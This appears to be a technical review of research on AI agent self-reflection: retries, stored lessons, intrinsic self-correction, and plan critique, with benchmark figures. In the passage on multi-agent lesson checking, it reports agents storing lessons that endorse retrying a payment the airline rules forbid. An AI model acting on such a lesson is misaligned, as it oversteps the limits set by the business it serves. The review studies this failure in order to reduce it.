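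A single retry with reflection solved 94 of the 119 failures, and a single fresh retry solved 67. By the tenth attempt, reflection had solved 117 and fresh retries had solved 110. With ten attempts and a reliable checker, the main benefit of reflection was fewer retries, 176 compared with 281. That rarely saved time, as the average time an agent spent on a problem fell for only four of the 12 models and rose for six. It didn't save tokens either, because each revision includes the old program and the diagnosis. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, took 11% less time with reflection but used 27% more tokens.

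The benefit depended heavily on what the agent learned from the failure. When the judge rejected a program, it gave a reason, and the next attempt succeeded in 41 of 44 cases. When the solution was valid but not good enough, the agent learned only that it had to improve, and the next attempt succeeded in 25 of 64 cases. GPT-6 Luna's failures were mostly of the second kind, and it did no better with reflection over its first three attempts. Even this vague feedback relied on a stored best value, which the user of a new solver would not have.

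Claude Sonnet 5's habit of labelling solutions optimal without proof accounts for much of the advantage. In one problem about cutting stock material into pieces, it found the best possible answer, 87 pieces, but treated a solver's "optimal" status as proof, although that status covered only the cutting patterns tried so far. It made the same mistake in all ten fresh attempts. With the judge's explanation, it added the missing check on the second attempt. If Cheng and colleagues count such programs as successes, reflection's lead after one retry shrinks from 27 problems to eight.

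That habit shows what reflection can offer that retries do not. Another attempt may avoid a mistake that an agent makes only some of the time, but it is little use against one that the agent makes every time. If a customer-service agent believes that faulty goods never need a photograph, ten fresh attempts at the kettle refund will probably all omit it, but a single "no photograph on file" message could be enough to correct the mistake. However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of the written diagnosis, because the reflecting agent also received its previous program.

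Reflecting during an attempt instead of after it removes the need for a reset but gives the agent less information to work with. In *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026) had a language model check a smart-home agent's work after every action for repeated errors and confused reasoning, and prompt a reflection if it found any. On 250 requests involving several devices, reflection changed the agent's score by no more than about one point with any of the six models tested. Five of the six models did better when they answered directly, without an agent loop. A second test, on recovering from faults such as power cuts, had only 25 cases, too few to show which method worked better.

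### Carrying lessons to other tasks

An agent that handles real refunds cannot rerun them, so the more useful lesson is often one that helps with the next customer. In *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe systems that carry lessons into later tasks. ExpeL compares failed and successful runs to extract general rules, and Voyager saves working pieces of code as reusable skills. They also warn that a stored lesson can preserve a mistake and spread it to later tasks.

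*SAMULE* (Ge, Romeo and colleagues, 2025) aims to improve an agent's reflections by training a small model to write them. First, a language model analyses failures on training tasks at three levels. It compares a failed trajectory with a known good answer to find the specific mistake. It then compares several attempts at the same task to build a list of error types and label the faulty steps. Finally, it groups errors of the same type from different tasks and writes general advice for avoiding them. A summary of all three analyses is used to train a 3-billion-parameter model to write such reflections from the failed trajectory alone. This small model then diagnoses the main agent's failures, and the main agent itself needs no training.

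On TravelPlanner, where the agent must plan a trip within a budget and a set of rules, Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 4.4% of cases in a single attempt, 5.6% with Reflexion and 20% with SAMULE. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the figures were 9.4%, 16.7% and 29.4%. In one example, a plan cost $2,064 against a budget of $1,900 and booked one night in a flat with a two-night minimum. SAMULE's reflection identified both errors. A rival method adapted from Retroformer, which also trains a model to reflect, attributed the failure to the locations and the timing of meals.

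On tau-bench, SAMULE passed 87.8% of retail tasks and 66% of airline tasks within three trials, compared with 82.6% and 56% for Reflexion. A single attempt passed 64.9% and 46.4%, but Ge and colleagues report no three-trial baseline without reflection, so this comparison shows little about how much reflection helped. The comparison with Reflexion is fairer because both methods had the same number of trials, although SAMULE had the advantage of training on similar tasks. SAMULE's list of error types also does not grow when the agent meets a new kind of failure.

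Ge and colleagues also tested a version for conversations that the agent cannot restart. The agent predicts each customer reply and reflects if the actual reply is very different. For example, if the shop's agent offers a refund for the toaster and expects thanks, the reply "No, the kettle!" would make it reflect while it can still correct the mistake. This version raised the pass rate in a single conversation from 64.9% to 76% in retail and from 46.4% to 55.3% for airlines. The customer's reply is feedback from outside the model, and an agent deployed by a company would also receive it.

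The most direct test of whether lessons from failure carry over to new tasks had much less favourable results. In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three systems that store lessons in different forms, using ten models. Each agent started with no lessons and worked through tasks that its model had already failed three times. It learned only from its failures, without being told whether or why it had failed. The lessons helped agents solve some of the tasks that had produced them. On unseen tasks, the lessons led to little lasting improvement and sometimes made results worse, even after 800 household tasks.

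Many of the lessons were wrong. In customer-service tasks, Zhao and colleagues found that 44% to 53% of the updates they reviewed for one mid-sized model, Qwen3.5-27B, misidentified the cause of the failure. For the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol, the figure was still 39%. Some lessons were bad rules based on sensible observations. One was to hand the case to a human after three failed explanations, even if the agent could still fix the problem.

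However, correcting the lessons was not enough. When Zhao and colleagues kept only lessons they had checked by hand, the agents solved more of the original tasks in all five settings. But in four of the five, they did no better on unseen tasks than agents with no lessons. The lessons were true but too closely tied to the task they came from. Telling the agents how they had been scored helped a little. Learning from successful runs helped much more, probably because a success contains a complete working procedure, while a failure mainly shows one that doesn't work. The successful runs came from easier tasks, so the comparison is not exact.

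Other 2026 results show that transfer is possible under narrower conditions. In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026), lessons drawn from 16 failed tasks and screened on 12 separate tasks raised success on 86 unseen tasks by 9 to 17 points. The lessons helped only where the agent still failed in the ways they addressed. They brought no gain on two sets of airline tasks, where the agent already succeeded 73% and 81% of the time and had no such failures left to fix.

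*Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) reports a similar gain on GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general assistants. Lessons from GAIA's easiest level raised accuracy on the next level from 40.7% to 51.2%, which means the agent recovered nine failures and lost no successes. Rerunning only the failed tasks would produce the same pattern, so plain retries might have recovered some of the nine.

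The lessons that transfer tend to be about how to work rather than what the answer is. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) examined coding tasks that an agent failed on its own but solved when given stored lessons from other kinds of programming work. Strategies for particular algorithms accounted for only 5.5% of the gains, and more came from habits such as making small edits, writing a test when none exists, and preparing for tools to fail. For the shop's agent, the equivalent habit would be to check an order's age before every refund. Remembering that the kettle was in the older of two orders would help with only one customer.

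## Reflecting without reliable feedback

In the experiments so far, reflection worked best when something outside the agent showed that it had failed, and how. A deployed agent often has no such signal. When the shop's agent has decided to refund the kettle, no test suite can check whether the decision is right. The agent can still reread its answer, with no new information, and decide whether to change it. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction. It may fix a wrong answer, but it may also replace a right answer with a wrong one.

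### When a second look helps

Suppose a model's first answer is right with probability *a*. On review, it fixes a share *f* of its wrong answers and spoils a share *s* of its right ones. Accuracy then changes by

(1 − *a*) × *f* − *a* × *s*

so review helps only if *f* / *s* is greater than *a* / (1 − *a*). A model that is right half the time only has to fix answers at a higher rate than it spoils them. At 80% accuracy, *f* must be more than four times *s*, and at 95% more than 19 times. If 80 of 100 refund decisions are right, a review that fixes five of the 20 wrong ones (25%) and spoils five of the 80 right ones (6.25%) achieves nothing. A better model has fewer wrong answers to fix and more right ones to lose, so review pays off less as models improve unless they also become much better at leaving right answers alone.

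*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) measured both rates for 29 open models on three benchmarks: BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), GSM8K (school mathematics) and Corr2Cause (questions about cause and effect). The table shows five of the results, with the ratio of *f* to *s* each model needed to break even.

| Model and benchmark | First answers right | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled | Ratio needed | Ratio achieved | Change in points |
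|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 0.2 | 1.8 | +25.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | 3.9 | 11.5 | +6.5 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | 6.1 | 14.6 | +1.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 8.4 | 6.4 | −1.1 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, GSM8K | 92.5% | 27.3% | 2.5% | 12.3 | 10.7 | −0.3 |

The two Llama models fixed the same share of their wrong answers. The smaller one changed right answers to wrong ones at more than three times the rate, but still gained 25.5 points because it had so few right answers to begin with. Its starting score of 17.4% is very low for school mathematics, so part of that gain may come from redoing the calculation rather than from spotting a mistake. The Phi result also needs careful interpretation, because a token limit cut off about half of the model's first attempts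 before it had finished reasoning.

Review lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and benchmark. On BoolQ, Zhang tried five review instructions on 11 models, and all five lowered average accuracy. A neutral instruction lowered it least, while instructions that pressed the model to change its answer made more correct answers wrong than they fixed.

A developer could try to review only the answers that need it. Zhang trained classifiers to predict, from the first answer and the model's confidence in it, whether a revision would help. For Qwen2.5 7B on BoolQ, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, but revising only the answers that the classifier selected raised it to 86.0%. For Qwen3-Coder 30B on Corr2Cause, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but revising only the selected answers produced no gain. These results are exploratory because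 the surviving records do not show that every classifier was tested only on new examples. It is safer to measure *f* and *s* on cases with known answers, using the same model, task and prompt as in deployment.

### How the early gains disappeared

The best-known evidence against intrinsic self-correction comes from Huang and colleagues (2023), who tested GPT-4 on a sample of 200 GSM8K problems. It solved 95.5% at the first attempt. When they used the known answers to stop it from revising correct solutions, accuracy rose to 97.5%. Without these oracle labels, accuracy fell to 91.5% after one round of review and 89.0% after two. After the second round, GPT-4 had 13 fewer correct answers than at the start, so it must have changed at least 13 of its 191 correct answers to wrong ones.

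One round of review cut GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, from 75.8% to 38.1%. Many of the wrong options look relevant to the question, and Huang and colleagues suggest that the request to review pushed the model towards one of them. They also tried three review prompts with GPT-4 Turbo, and none improved on the accuracy of its first answers.

Having several copies of a model criticise one another did not solve the problem. In the same study, three copies of GPT-3.5 answered the full GSM8K test set, read one another's answers and revised their own. The table compares this debate with a majority vote over independent answers.

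| Total answers generated | Debate | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | – | 82.5% |
| 6 | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| 9 | 83.0% | 88.2% |

Debate did improve on a single answer, which was right 76.7% of the time. But nine answers from debate were barely better than a vote over three independent ones. Each copy of the model added another sample but no outside evidence, and voting was a better way to use those samples.

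### Hard questions and easy checks

*When Hindsight is Not 20/20* (Li, Yang and Ettinger, 2024) examined how question difficulty affects reflection. GPT-3.5 wrote several independent answers to each question, criticised each one, and wrote a final answer. This raised scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, but lowered accuracy on HotpotQA from 80.3% to 76.2%.

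The researchers then varied how many of the ten candidate answers to each HotpotQA question were right. Criticism stopped helping once about 20% of the candidates were right for questions that people had rated easy, about 30% for medium questions, and about 50% for hard ones. Many of the wrong candidates were answers to slightly altered questions, so the exact thresholds may not apply to a model's natural mistakes. The advice to sample a few answers and leave them alone if they agree is still sensible, because agreement suggests that the model is already reliable on that question.

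How easily the model can check an answer may matter more than how hard the question is. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested newer models on SAT problems, where a model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Finding these values can be very hard, but checking them only takes going through the formula clause by clause. Reviewing answers raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6% without making any right answer wrong, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 97% to 100%. Across all five models tested, review turned right answers wrong in at most 2.1% of cases.

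On expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which the model has no simple way to check, Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 10.6% of all answers and made 9.3% wrong, for a net gain of about one point. In the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell. A review step that changes nearly everything effectively replaces the first answer, and developers can spot this without knowing any correct answers.

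Stav and colleagues compared review with a single attempt but not with a second independent one, so their results do not show that review is the best use of the extra computation. However, the low rate of spoiled answers on SAT is hard to explain unless the models checked their solutions. The shop's agent can similarly check whether an order is more than 60 days old, if it has the order date, but it cannot check in this way whether it handled the customer correctly.

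### Reasoning models still struggle to fix what they notice

Reasoning models write out their working at length before they answer, and often check it along the way. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,427 solutions to mathematics problems from each of eight such models, counting everything after the model first reached an answer as reflection. In more than 90% of cases, reflection confirmed the previous answer. It turned a wrong answer into a right one in mostly under 2% of cases.

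This checking raised final accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points and used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens. The models checked their work more on easy problems than on hard ones, the opposite of what the break-even condition implies they should do. Unlike GPT-4 in 2023, these models gained from reviewing their work, but most of their accuracy came from the first answer.

A separate request to review adds little on top of that. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) gave models and human annotators the same questions twice, the second time with an earlier answer attached. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rose from 94.8% to 95.3% on a four-option mathematics task and fell from 53.6% to 52.0% on questions about the order of events. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 did not gain reliably either. Human annotators improved from 83.0% to 88.0% on the mathematics task. All five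 main models became less accurate on the second pass when guessing a film reviewer's rating from the text of the review. A more neutral prompt reduced this drop, so part of it came from asking the models to agree or disagree with the earlier rating.

The models detected some of their errors. On the mathematics task, they changed wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, but often to another wrong answer. To test correction separately from detection, Tao and colleagues told each model whether its answer was right, without giving the solution. A model that ruled out its first choice and guessed among the other three options would correct a third of its wrong answers. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37%, but GPT-4o corrected only 33%, and Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B about 17%. The feedback helped mainly by stopping the models from changing right answers.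 They kept at least 97% of these.

Models correct errors better when they have more precise information about them. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, asked models to find the first mistake in a worked solution. GPT-4 did best, but even on simple tasks such as sorting words alphabetically, it was right only 52.9% of the time with its most successful prompt. When they gave a model the location of the mistake, its accuracy improved on all five tasks. Similarly, an agent that knows it misread the order date can correct that directly, without searching the whole trajectory for the reason its refund was wrong.

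### When a wrong diagnosis becomes a memory

A wrong revision normally spoils one answer, but if the agent stores its explanation as a lesson, as Reflexion does, the same mistake can affect every later trial. In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) use the term "memory confabulation" for cases where an agent stores a false account of its task or its failure and keeps acting on it, even though each new trial begins with the correct instructions.

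One analysis used old Reflexion logs in which GPT-3.5 attempted 134 ALFWorld household tasks up to 15 times. Fifty of the tasks required at least one reflection. In 16 of those 50, at least half of the later reflections were near-copies of earlier ones, and none of the 121 reflections stored for those 16 tasks named the object the agent was supposed to handle. In one case, the task was to put a cool mug in a coffee machine, but all 14 reflections were about a tomato and a microwave.

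Dixit and colleagues reran the 16 tasks with up to ten trials each. They tried two remedies: making the reflection quote the failed step, and having code extract the failures. They also ran ordinary Reflexion with a newer model, GPT-4o mini, to see whether the problem came from a weak model.

| Version | Reflections naming the right object | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, memory wiped before each trial | – | 2 of 16 |
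| GPT-3.5, reflection must quote the failed step | not reported | 2 of 16 |
| GPT-3.5, code extracts the failures | 86% | 3 of 16 |
| GPT-4o mini, ordinary Reflexion | 100% | 2 of 16 |

Without memory, the agent needed only one trial to solve two tasks that had previously taken seven and eight trials. In the third version, a short program searched the trajectory for repeated actions and actions that had produced the response "Nothing happens", and added them to the reflection prompt. The agent then almost always named the right object but solved only one more task than it had without memory. GPT-4o mini named the right object every time and did no better. Correct memories evidently help little if the agent cannot carry out the task.

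The paper's figures cast doubt on its starting point, though. It reports that ordinary Reflexion with GPT-3.5 solved none of the 16 tasks within ten trials, but its table of trials-to-solve lists values from 2 to 14 for the same tasks. Twelve of those values are below ten, so if they are correct, the original agent solved those 12 tasks within the limit. Without memory, the agent solved two of them faster but failed the other ten.

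It is also hard to see how an agent could deliver a mug while looking for a tomato in every trial. The analysis may have matched some of the old reflections to the wrong tasks. The reruns, in which nearly all reflections named the right object, do not rule this out. The study plausibly explains how a false lesson could persist, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens, particularly in newer models.

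Dixit and colleagues also argue that vague feedback makes reflections repeat. They report stuck cases in 32% of the ALFWorld tasks that needed reflection, 82% in WebShop and 46% in HotpotQA. In all three, the agent learned only that it had failed. The figure was 17% in HumanEval, where failed tests gave more detail. But the HotpotQA figure counts questions the agent never answered correctly, not repeated reflections, and the HumanEval figure is based on four of 23 problems. When the researchers added the failed tests to the prompt for those four, the agent solved one it had previously missed and failed one it had previously solved.

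### Which part of a diagnosis matters

Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *BenchTrace*. They collected 1,821 recorded runs from six tasks, including text adventures, household chores, web shopping and travel planning. Two language models marked the main errors in each run, and a human expert settled their disagreements. GPT-4.1 and the open model Qwen3 32B then had to determine whether each run contained a failure worth addressing, at which steps it occurred, and what caused it.

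Both models recognised failures in about 94% of runs, but the dataset consists mostly of failed runs, so this is weak evidence that the models would leave a good run alone. Finding the right steps was harder. Even when given the correct steps, the models chose the right type of error only 56% of the time (GPT-4.1) and 45% of the time (Qwen3). Fewer than 30% of runs passed all three questions in sequence, and wrong diagnoses were the most common reason for failing.

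The second half of the benchmark tests whether a lesson changes what an agent does. The agent first learns from a recorded run that contains a certain kind of error. The experimenters then place it in another run just before the same kind of error occurred and check whether it avoids the error. For single-step errors, the table gives avoidance rates by how much of the earlier diagnosis was correct.

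| What the model got right | Error avoided if right | Error avoided otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| That a failure occurred | 38.5% | 25.0% (difference could be chance) |
| That, and where it occurred | 34.6% | 39.6% |
| Both, and what caused it | 48.5% | 37.3% |

Only a fully correct diagnosis was associated with a clearly higher chance of avoiding the error. The second row includes cases in which the model also named the right cause, which raises the row's avoidance rate. Removing them leaves 382 cases in which the model found the right place but named the wrong cause, and the published rates imply that it avoided the error in only about 21% of these. A convincing but wrong explanation of the right step may be worse than no lesson. These are correlations, however, and runs that are hard to diagnose may also contain errors that are hard to avoid. The automatic measure of avoidance was right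 in about 82% of the cases that annotators checked.

Reflexion made little difference in these tests. With Qwen3, it changed the avoidance rate by between −4 and +7 points across the six tasks, compared with an agent that learned nothing. With GPT-4.1, it slightly lowered the rate on both tasks tested. In the text adventures, agents were less likely to avoid an error when they had studied nine unrelated runs after the relevant one. When the lesson came from a different game, every learning method scored below the agent without memory.

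### Letting other agents write and check the lessons

If an agent cannot reliably diagnose its own failures, other agents could do it. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built on this idea, called Execute-Distill-Verify. Two different models each attempt a task twice, without seeing each other's work. A third model compares the four attempts, along with the task's rules and any feedback from the tools, and proposes lessons. The first two models then vote separately on each lesson, and the system stores it only if both approve. No step uses the correct answers. Once all the lessons have been collected, a single agent uses them on new attempts.

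The target is a lesson that recommends a mistake. For example, an airline's rules forbid paying for a booking change with a travel certificate. An agent tries it, the system rejects the payment, and the agent concludes that it did the steps in the wrong order. Later agents then get a stored lesson to reorder the steps and try the forbidden payment again. In retail tasks with at least one failed run, human annotators found that 22% of the lessons an agent had written about its own runs endorsed an error in this way, compared with 11% for RB-MaTTS, in which one model compares four of its own runs, and 5% for Execute-Distill-Verify.

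Zhu and colleagues also tested the collections on customer-service tasks that were not used to build them. The table gives the average single-attempt success rate across airline, retail and telecom tasks from τ²-bench, with MiniMax-M2.1 as the agent in every case.

| Source of the lessons | Success on new tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 76.4% |
| Agent reflects on its own run | 76.5% |
| One model compares four of its runs (RB-MaTTS) | 81.1% |
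| Execute-Distill-Verify | 85.1% |

Ordinary self-reflection barely helped, which agrees with the poor transfer that Zhao and colleagues found. Much of the improvement came from comparing several runs of the same task, probably because those runs often included a successful one.

The final vote seems to contribute less. On retail tasks that the system had already seen, success was 87.1% without the vote and 88.6% with it, and the paper gives no error bars for that difference. The vote did raise the share of correct lessons, from 80% of those proposed to 96.5% of those that both models approved, but the reviewers also rejected 18% of the correct lessons. Because both reviewers had attempted the task, they could share a misconception and approve it.

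Another experiment shows that wrong lessons harm an agent's performance. The researchers selected new retail tasks for which the agent would retrieve a lesson that people had confirmed was wrong, and ran them 60 times under each of three conditions. With the wrong lesson, the agent repeated the error in 50% of runs and completed the task in 40%. Removing the lesson reduced repeated errors to 30% and raised completion to 55%, while correcting it reduced repeated errors to 20% and raised completion to 65%. Selecting tasks this way exaggerates the harm to an average task, but it isolates the lesson's effect better than comparing whole systems does.

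Building the lessons used 85% more tokens than simple self-reflection, but the agent then used 21% fewer tokens per task than it did without memory. If the shop handles many similar requests, the tokens saved could exceed those used to build the lessons.

### Practical choices

Improving the feedback is often what helps most. Badrinarayan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Counterexamples as Feedback for Agent Self-Correction*, asked Gemini 3 Flash Preview to write 30 regular expressions (patterns that match certain strings of text). It solved five at the first attempt. With up to four attempts, it solved eight when it only reviewed its own work, seven when told how many tests had failed, and 27 when shown examples of strings that its pattern had wrongly accepted or rejected.

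Those examples came from the same tests that determined the score, which inflates the result. In a longer run, all 30 patterns eventually passed, but additional tests found errors in seven that further repair attempts did not fix. Even so, the gap between seven and 27 is large given that only the error message changed. The shop's refund tool should likewise name the rule that a rejected refund would break.

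When tools return uninformative messages, a few lines of code can extract facts from the trajectory, such as repeated calls, rejected calls, and refunds that the agent announced but that do not appear in the database. The reflection prompt should state these facts, so that the model only has to work out the cause and the next step. This removes one source of false diagnoses, although the ALFWorld reruns suggest that it will not be enough for an agent that lacks the skill to complete the task.

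An agent should not be the only judge of the lessons from its own actions, because models are poor at catching their own mistakes. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) describes earlier tests of 14 open models, which often failed to correct errors in their own output but could correct the same errors when they came from a user. This blind spot had an average rate of 64.5%, and adding the word "Wait" after the model's answer cut that rate by 89.3%. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), the rate for Claude Sonnet 4 was 41.4%.

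Presenting a model's work as someone else's seems an easy way to help it fix errors, but these tests used only outputs that contain an error, so they don't measure how often the model spoils right answers. Tao and colleagues found that models revised other models' answers more often than their own, with less consistent results. A developer should therefore test a reviewer on good runs as well as bad ones. The reviewer also needs the original trajectory and the shop's rules. Using a different model as the reviewer may help a little. In Zhu and colleagues' retail tests, versions that used one model in every role reached 86.6% to 87.1%, compared with 88.6% for the version that mixed models.

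Finally, if an agent fails again and its new reflection is nearly identical to an old one, it should discard both before the next trial. This takes one trial and may stop the agent from relying on a false explanation. Deleting the reflections may not be enough if the agent also stores its trajectories, because it can derive the same false lesson again from the mistaken actions it took while following it.

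*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) tested a design that keeps only the trajectories and their outcomes. For each task, the agent retrieves similar past runs, writes fresh advice from them if that has helped before, and then discards the advice. This had a higher success rate than storing the advice permanently in all nine combinations of three open models and three benchmarks. With Qwen3-Coder-Next on WebShop, for example, it succeeded in 54.0% of tasks, compared with 38.3% when the advice was stored. The design still relies on knowing which past runs succeeded, so the shop would have to record whether each refund later proved correct.

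## Anticipatory reflection: looking for errors before acting

Reflection after a failure comes too late if the agent has already sent a refund. Anticipatory reflection happens before each action or before the agent starts on a plan. Just before an action, the agent knows the most about the situation because it has already opened the order and read the policy, but it considers only that action. Reviewing the whole plan can catch a missing step, such as asking for the photograph, but at that point the agent has not found most of the facts. In both cases, the agent has no error message or failed test to work from because nothing has gone wrong yet.

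### Preparing alternatives before each action

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Devil's Advocate*, applied the idea to single actions on websites. Their agent divides the task into subtasks and then works as follows:

1. The model proposes an action.
2. A follow-up prompt reads, "If your answer above is not correct, instead, the next action should be", and the model supplies one or more alternatives.
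3. The program puts the alternatives on a stack, a list from which it always takes the top item, and places the original action on top.
4. The agent carries out the top action, and the model judges whether the result fits the subtask.
5. If it does not, the agent goes back to the earlier page and tries the next alternative.
6. If the stack runs out before the task is complete, the model reviews its notes and writes a new plan.

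In one task, the agent has to find the colour of a picture frame that a customer bought in September 2022. It proposes opening order 179 and names order 175 as the alternative. Order 179 contains no picture frame, so the agent returns to the list and opens order 175.

In response to the follow-up prompt, the agent proposes a different action rather than predicting what might go wrong, and it still tries its original action first. The method therefore speeds up recovery from mistakes more than it prevents them. That is enough in the picture frame example, because opening the wrong order does no harm.

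The test used GPT-4 on WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on working copies of sites such as a shop, a forum and a map. All three methods in the table could revise their plans after a failure, and the table shows their success rates after seven rounds.

| Method | Tasks solved | Actions in first trial | Actions in last trial | Plan revisions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan and act | 19.8% | 4.01 | 4.47 | 2.03 |
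| Tree search | 22.7% | 6.08 | 6.45 | 1.16 |
| Devil's Advocate | 23.5% | 6.39 | 7.07 | 0.64 |

Tree search, a version of LATS, also kept alternatives to fall back on, but it sampled them directly instead of asking the follow-up question. Comparing the two agents therefore comes close to isolating the effect of that question. Their scores differ by 0.8 points, or about seven of the 812 tasks. If the two runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 2 points. Even in a paired comparison, a seven-task difference would be statistically significant only if there were no more than about ten tasks where one agent succeeded and the other failed.

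Wang and colleagues also report 45% fewer plan revisions than tree search. However, trials became 5% to 10% longer, and each action needs extra model calls to produce alternatives and check results, so revising plans less often may not make the agent cheaper to run.

The researchers corrected some of the grading by hand. For example, WebArena's grader accepted only one of two web addresses that led to the same page of headphones. The corrections were reasonable, but with a gap of seven tasks, a few corrections could decide which method comes first. *ActionEngine* (2026) describes the same weakness in the grader, and *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) uses WebArena-Verified, a later release with audited tasks and stricter scoring. Scores have also risen since the 2024 result, which is now mainly of historical interest. *Web Agents Should Use Typed Actions Instead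 of Click-Based Browsing* (2026) cites a leading system that solves 61.7% of WebArena tasks.

### Criticising a plan before it starts

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *PreFlect*, moved the reflection to the plan and gave the agent a list of known mistakes to look for. To build the list, they ran an agent three times on each of 100 research questions. They kept the 32 questions on which it both succeeded and failed, and had a language model compare the runs. The model produced 68 diagnoses and merged them into four types of error, one of which the researchers dropped as too narrow. The other three were:

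- failing to check an answer against every condition in the question;
- relying on search snippets or summaries without reading the source properly;
- persisting with a tool that cannot do the job.

In one example, the question was about an actor who appeared in *Sleepy Hollow* and in the final six Harry Potter films. In a failed run, the agent chose Richard Griffiths without checking that he was in all six, while in a successful run the agent checked and chose Michael Gambon.

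When the agent gets a new task, a separate instance of the same model reads the agent's plan, the list of errors, the available tools and a summary of any earlier actions. It can flag at most two critical errors, and if it flags any, it rewrites the plan using the examples. The agent can also request a new plan when it gets stuck, and each new plan goes through the same review.

In one run, the agent had to find the meaning of a symbol in the banner of a defunct website. After 14 unsuccessful steps, it proposed retrieving an archived image of the banner. The reviewer noted that the agent's browsing tool could not fetch images and told it to read the archived page's text instead, which led to the answer. The reviewer's warning drew on what the agent had learned from failing earlier in the run.

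The table shows results on 165 GAIA tasks with GPT-4.1. The basic agent uses Smolagents, an open-source framework.

| Version | Success rate | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 46.1% | 76 |
| Basic agent with Reflexion | 49.7% | 82 |
| PreFlect without the list of errors | 50.3% | 83 |
| PreFlect without replanning | 51.5% | 85 |
| PreFlect | 58.2% | 96 |

Without the list, the agent still criticised its plans and replanned when it got stuck, but it solved only one more task than with Reflexion. Asking a model to imagine what could go wrong seems to achieve little unless the model knows what usually goes wrong. Even the seven-task gain over the basic agent may come partly from replanning, because no version of the agent had replanning alone.

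These differences are small and come from single runs. PreFlect's lead over Reflexion is 8.5 points, with a standard error of about 5.5 if the runs are treated as independent. Oddly, nine of the 11 extra tasks solved with replanning were at GAIA's easiest level, where an agent should need it least. But PreFlect also raised the score from 50.3% to 59.4% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 50.3% to 60.6% in a different agent framework, so the overall gain is unlikely to be pure luck.

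The experiment lacks a simple baseline in which the agent's instructions include the three error types when it first writes the plan. Huang and colleagues found in a writing task that information in a correction prompt can work better in the original prompt. If the same is true here, a developer could get much of the benefit without a reviewer.

PreFlect's reviewer flagged 74% of the plans it read, and nearly two-thirds of the errors it identified were missing checks on the conditions in the question. Wang and colleagues did not measure how many of the flagged plans would have worked anyway. A short plan nearly always leaves out some check, so a reviewer that mostly flags missing checks may work more like a standing instruction to add them than like an error detector. With PreFlect, the total cost rose by 17.6%, from $46.31 to $54.48, but the cost per solved task fell from about 61 to 57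 cents.

### When a critique helps and when it gets in the way

*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured more directly how much a list of errors helps. Six open models revised either a complete plan or only their next action. The criticism came from the model itself or from a separate critic, with or without a list of six error types. The table gives the change in the share of correct answers, in percentage points, averaged over the six models.

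| Who criticised, and how | Complete plan | Next action |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself, no list | +3.4 | −7.9 |
| The model itself, with the list | +21.7 | −5.0 |
| Separate critic, no list | +14.8 | +3.7 |
| Separate critic, with the list | +30.8 | +4.7 |

Self-criticism hardly improved complete plans without a list of error types, which agrees with the PreFlect ablation. Adding a list of six types improved the plans a great deal, but the size of that gain is suspect because the language model that graded the plans used the same six types.

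Self-criticism of the next action did more harm than good, with or without the list. The break-even rule for self-correction explains part of this. The models initially got 9% to 31% of complete plans right, but 60% to 79% of next actions, so self-criticism had far more correct next actions to change into wrong ones. For the shop's agent, this favours one careful review of the plan over a general "are you sure?" before every click.

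Correcting a plan before acting may improve task results only slightly. Sun and colleagues had three models carry out their plans on 200 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, before and after Gemini 3 Pro critiqued the plans. The share of plans judged correct rose by 30 to 40 percentage points, but the average reward for completing the tasks rose by only 0.03 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. A correct plan can still fail if the agent misreads the customer's next message. The critic also seems to have had reference information that a deployed reviewer would lack.

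Capable agents may already do much of this checking unprompted. *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?* (2026) tested a coding agent that sets up engineering simulations, with and without an instruction to reflect on the files before running the solver. The agent completed 106 of 110 tasks either way. It had little room to improve and could repair mistakes after a run, so the result is weak evidence about harder tasks where the first attempt counts.

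### Simulating the result of an action

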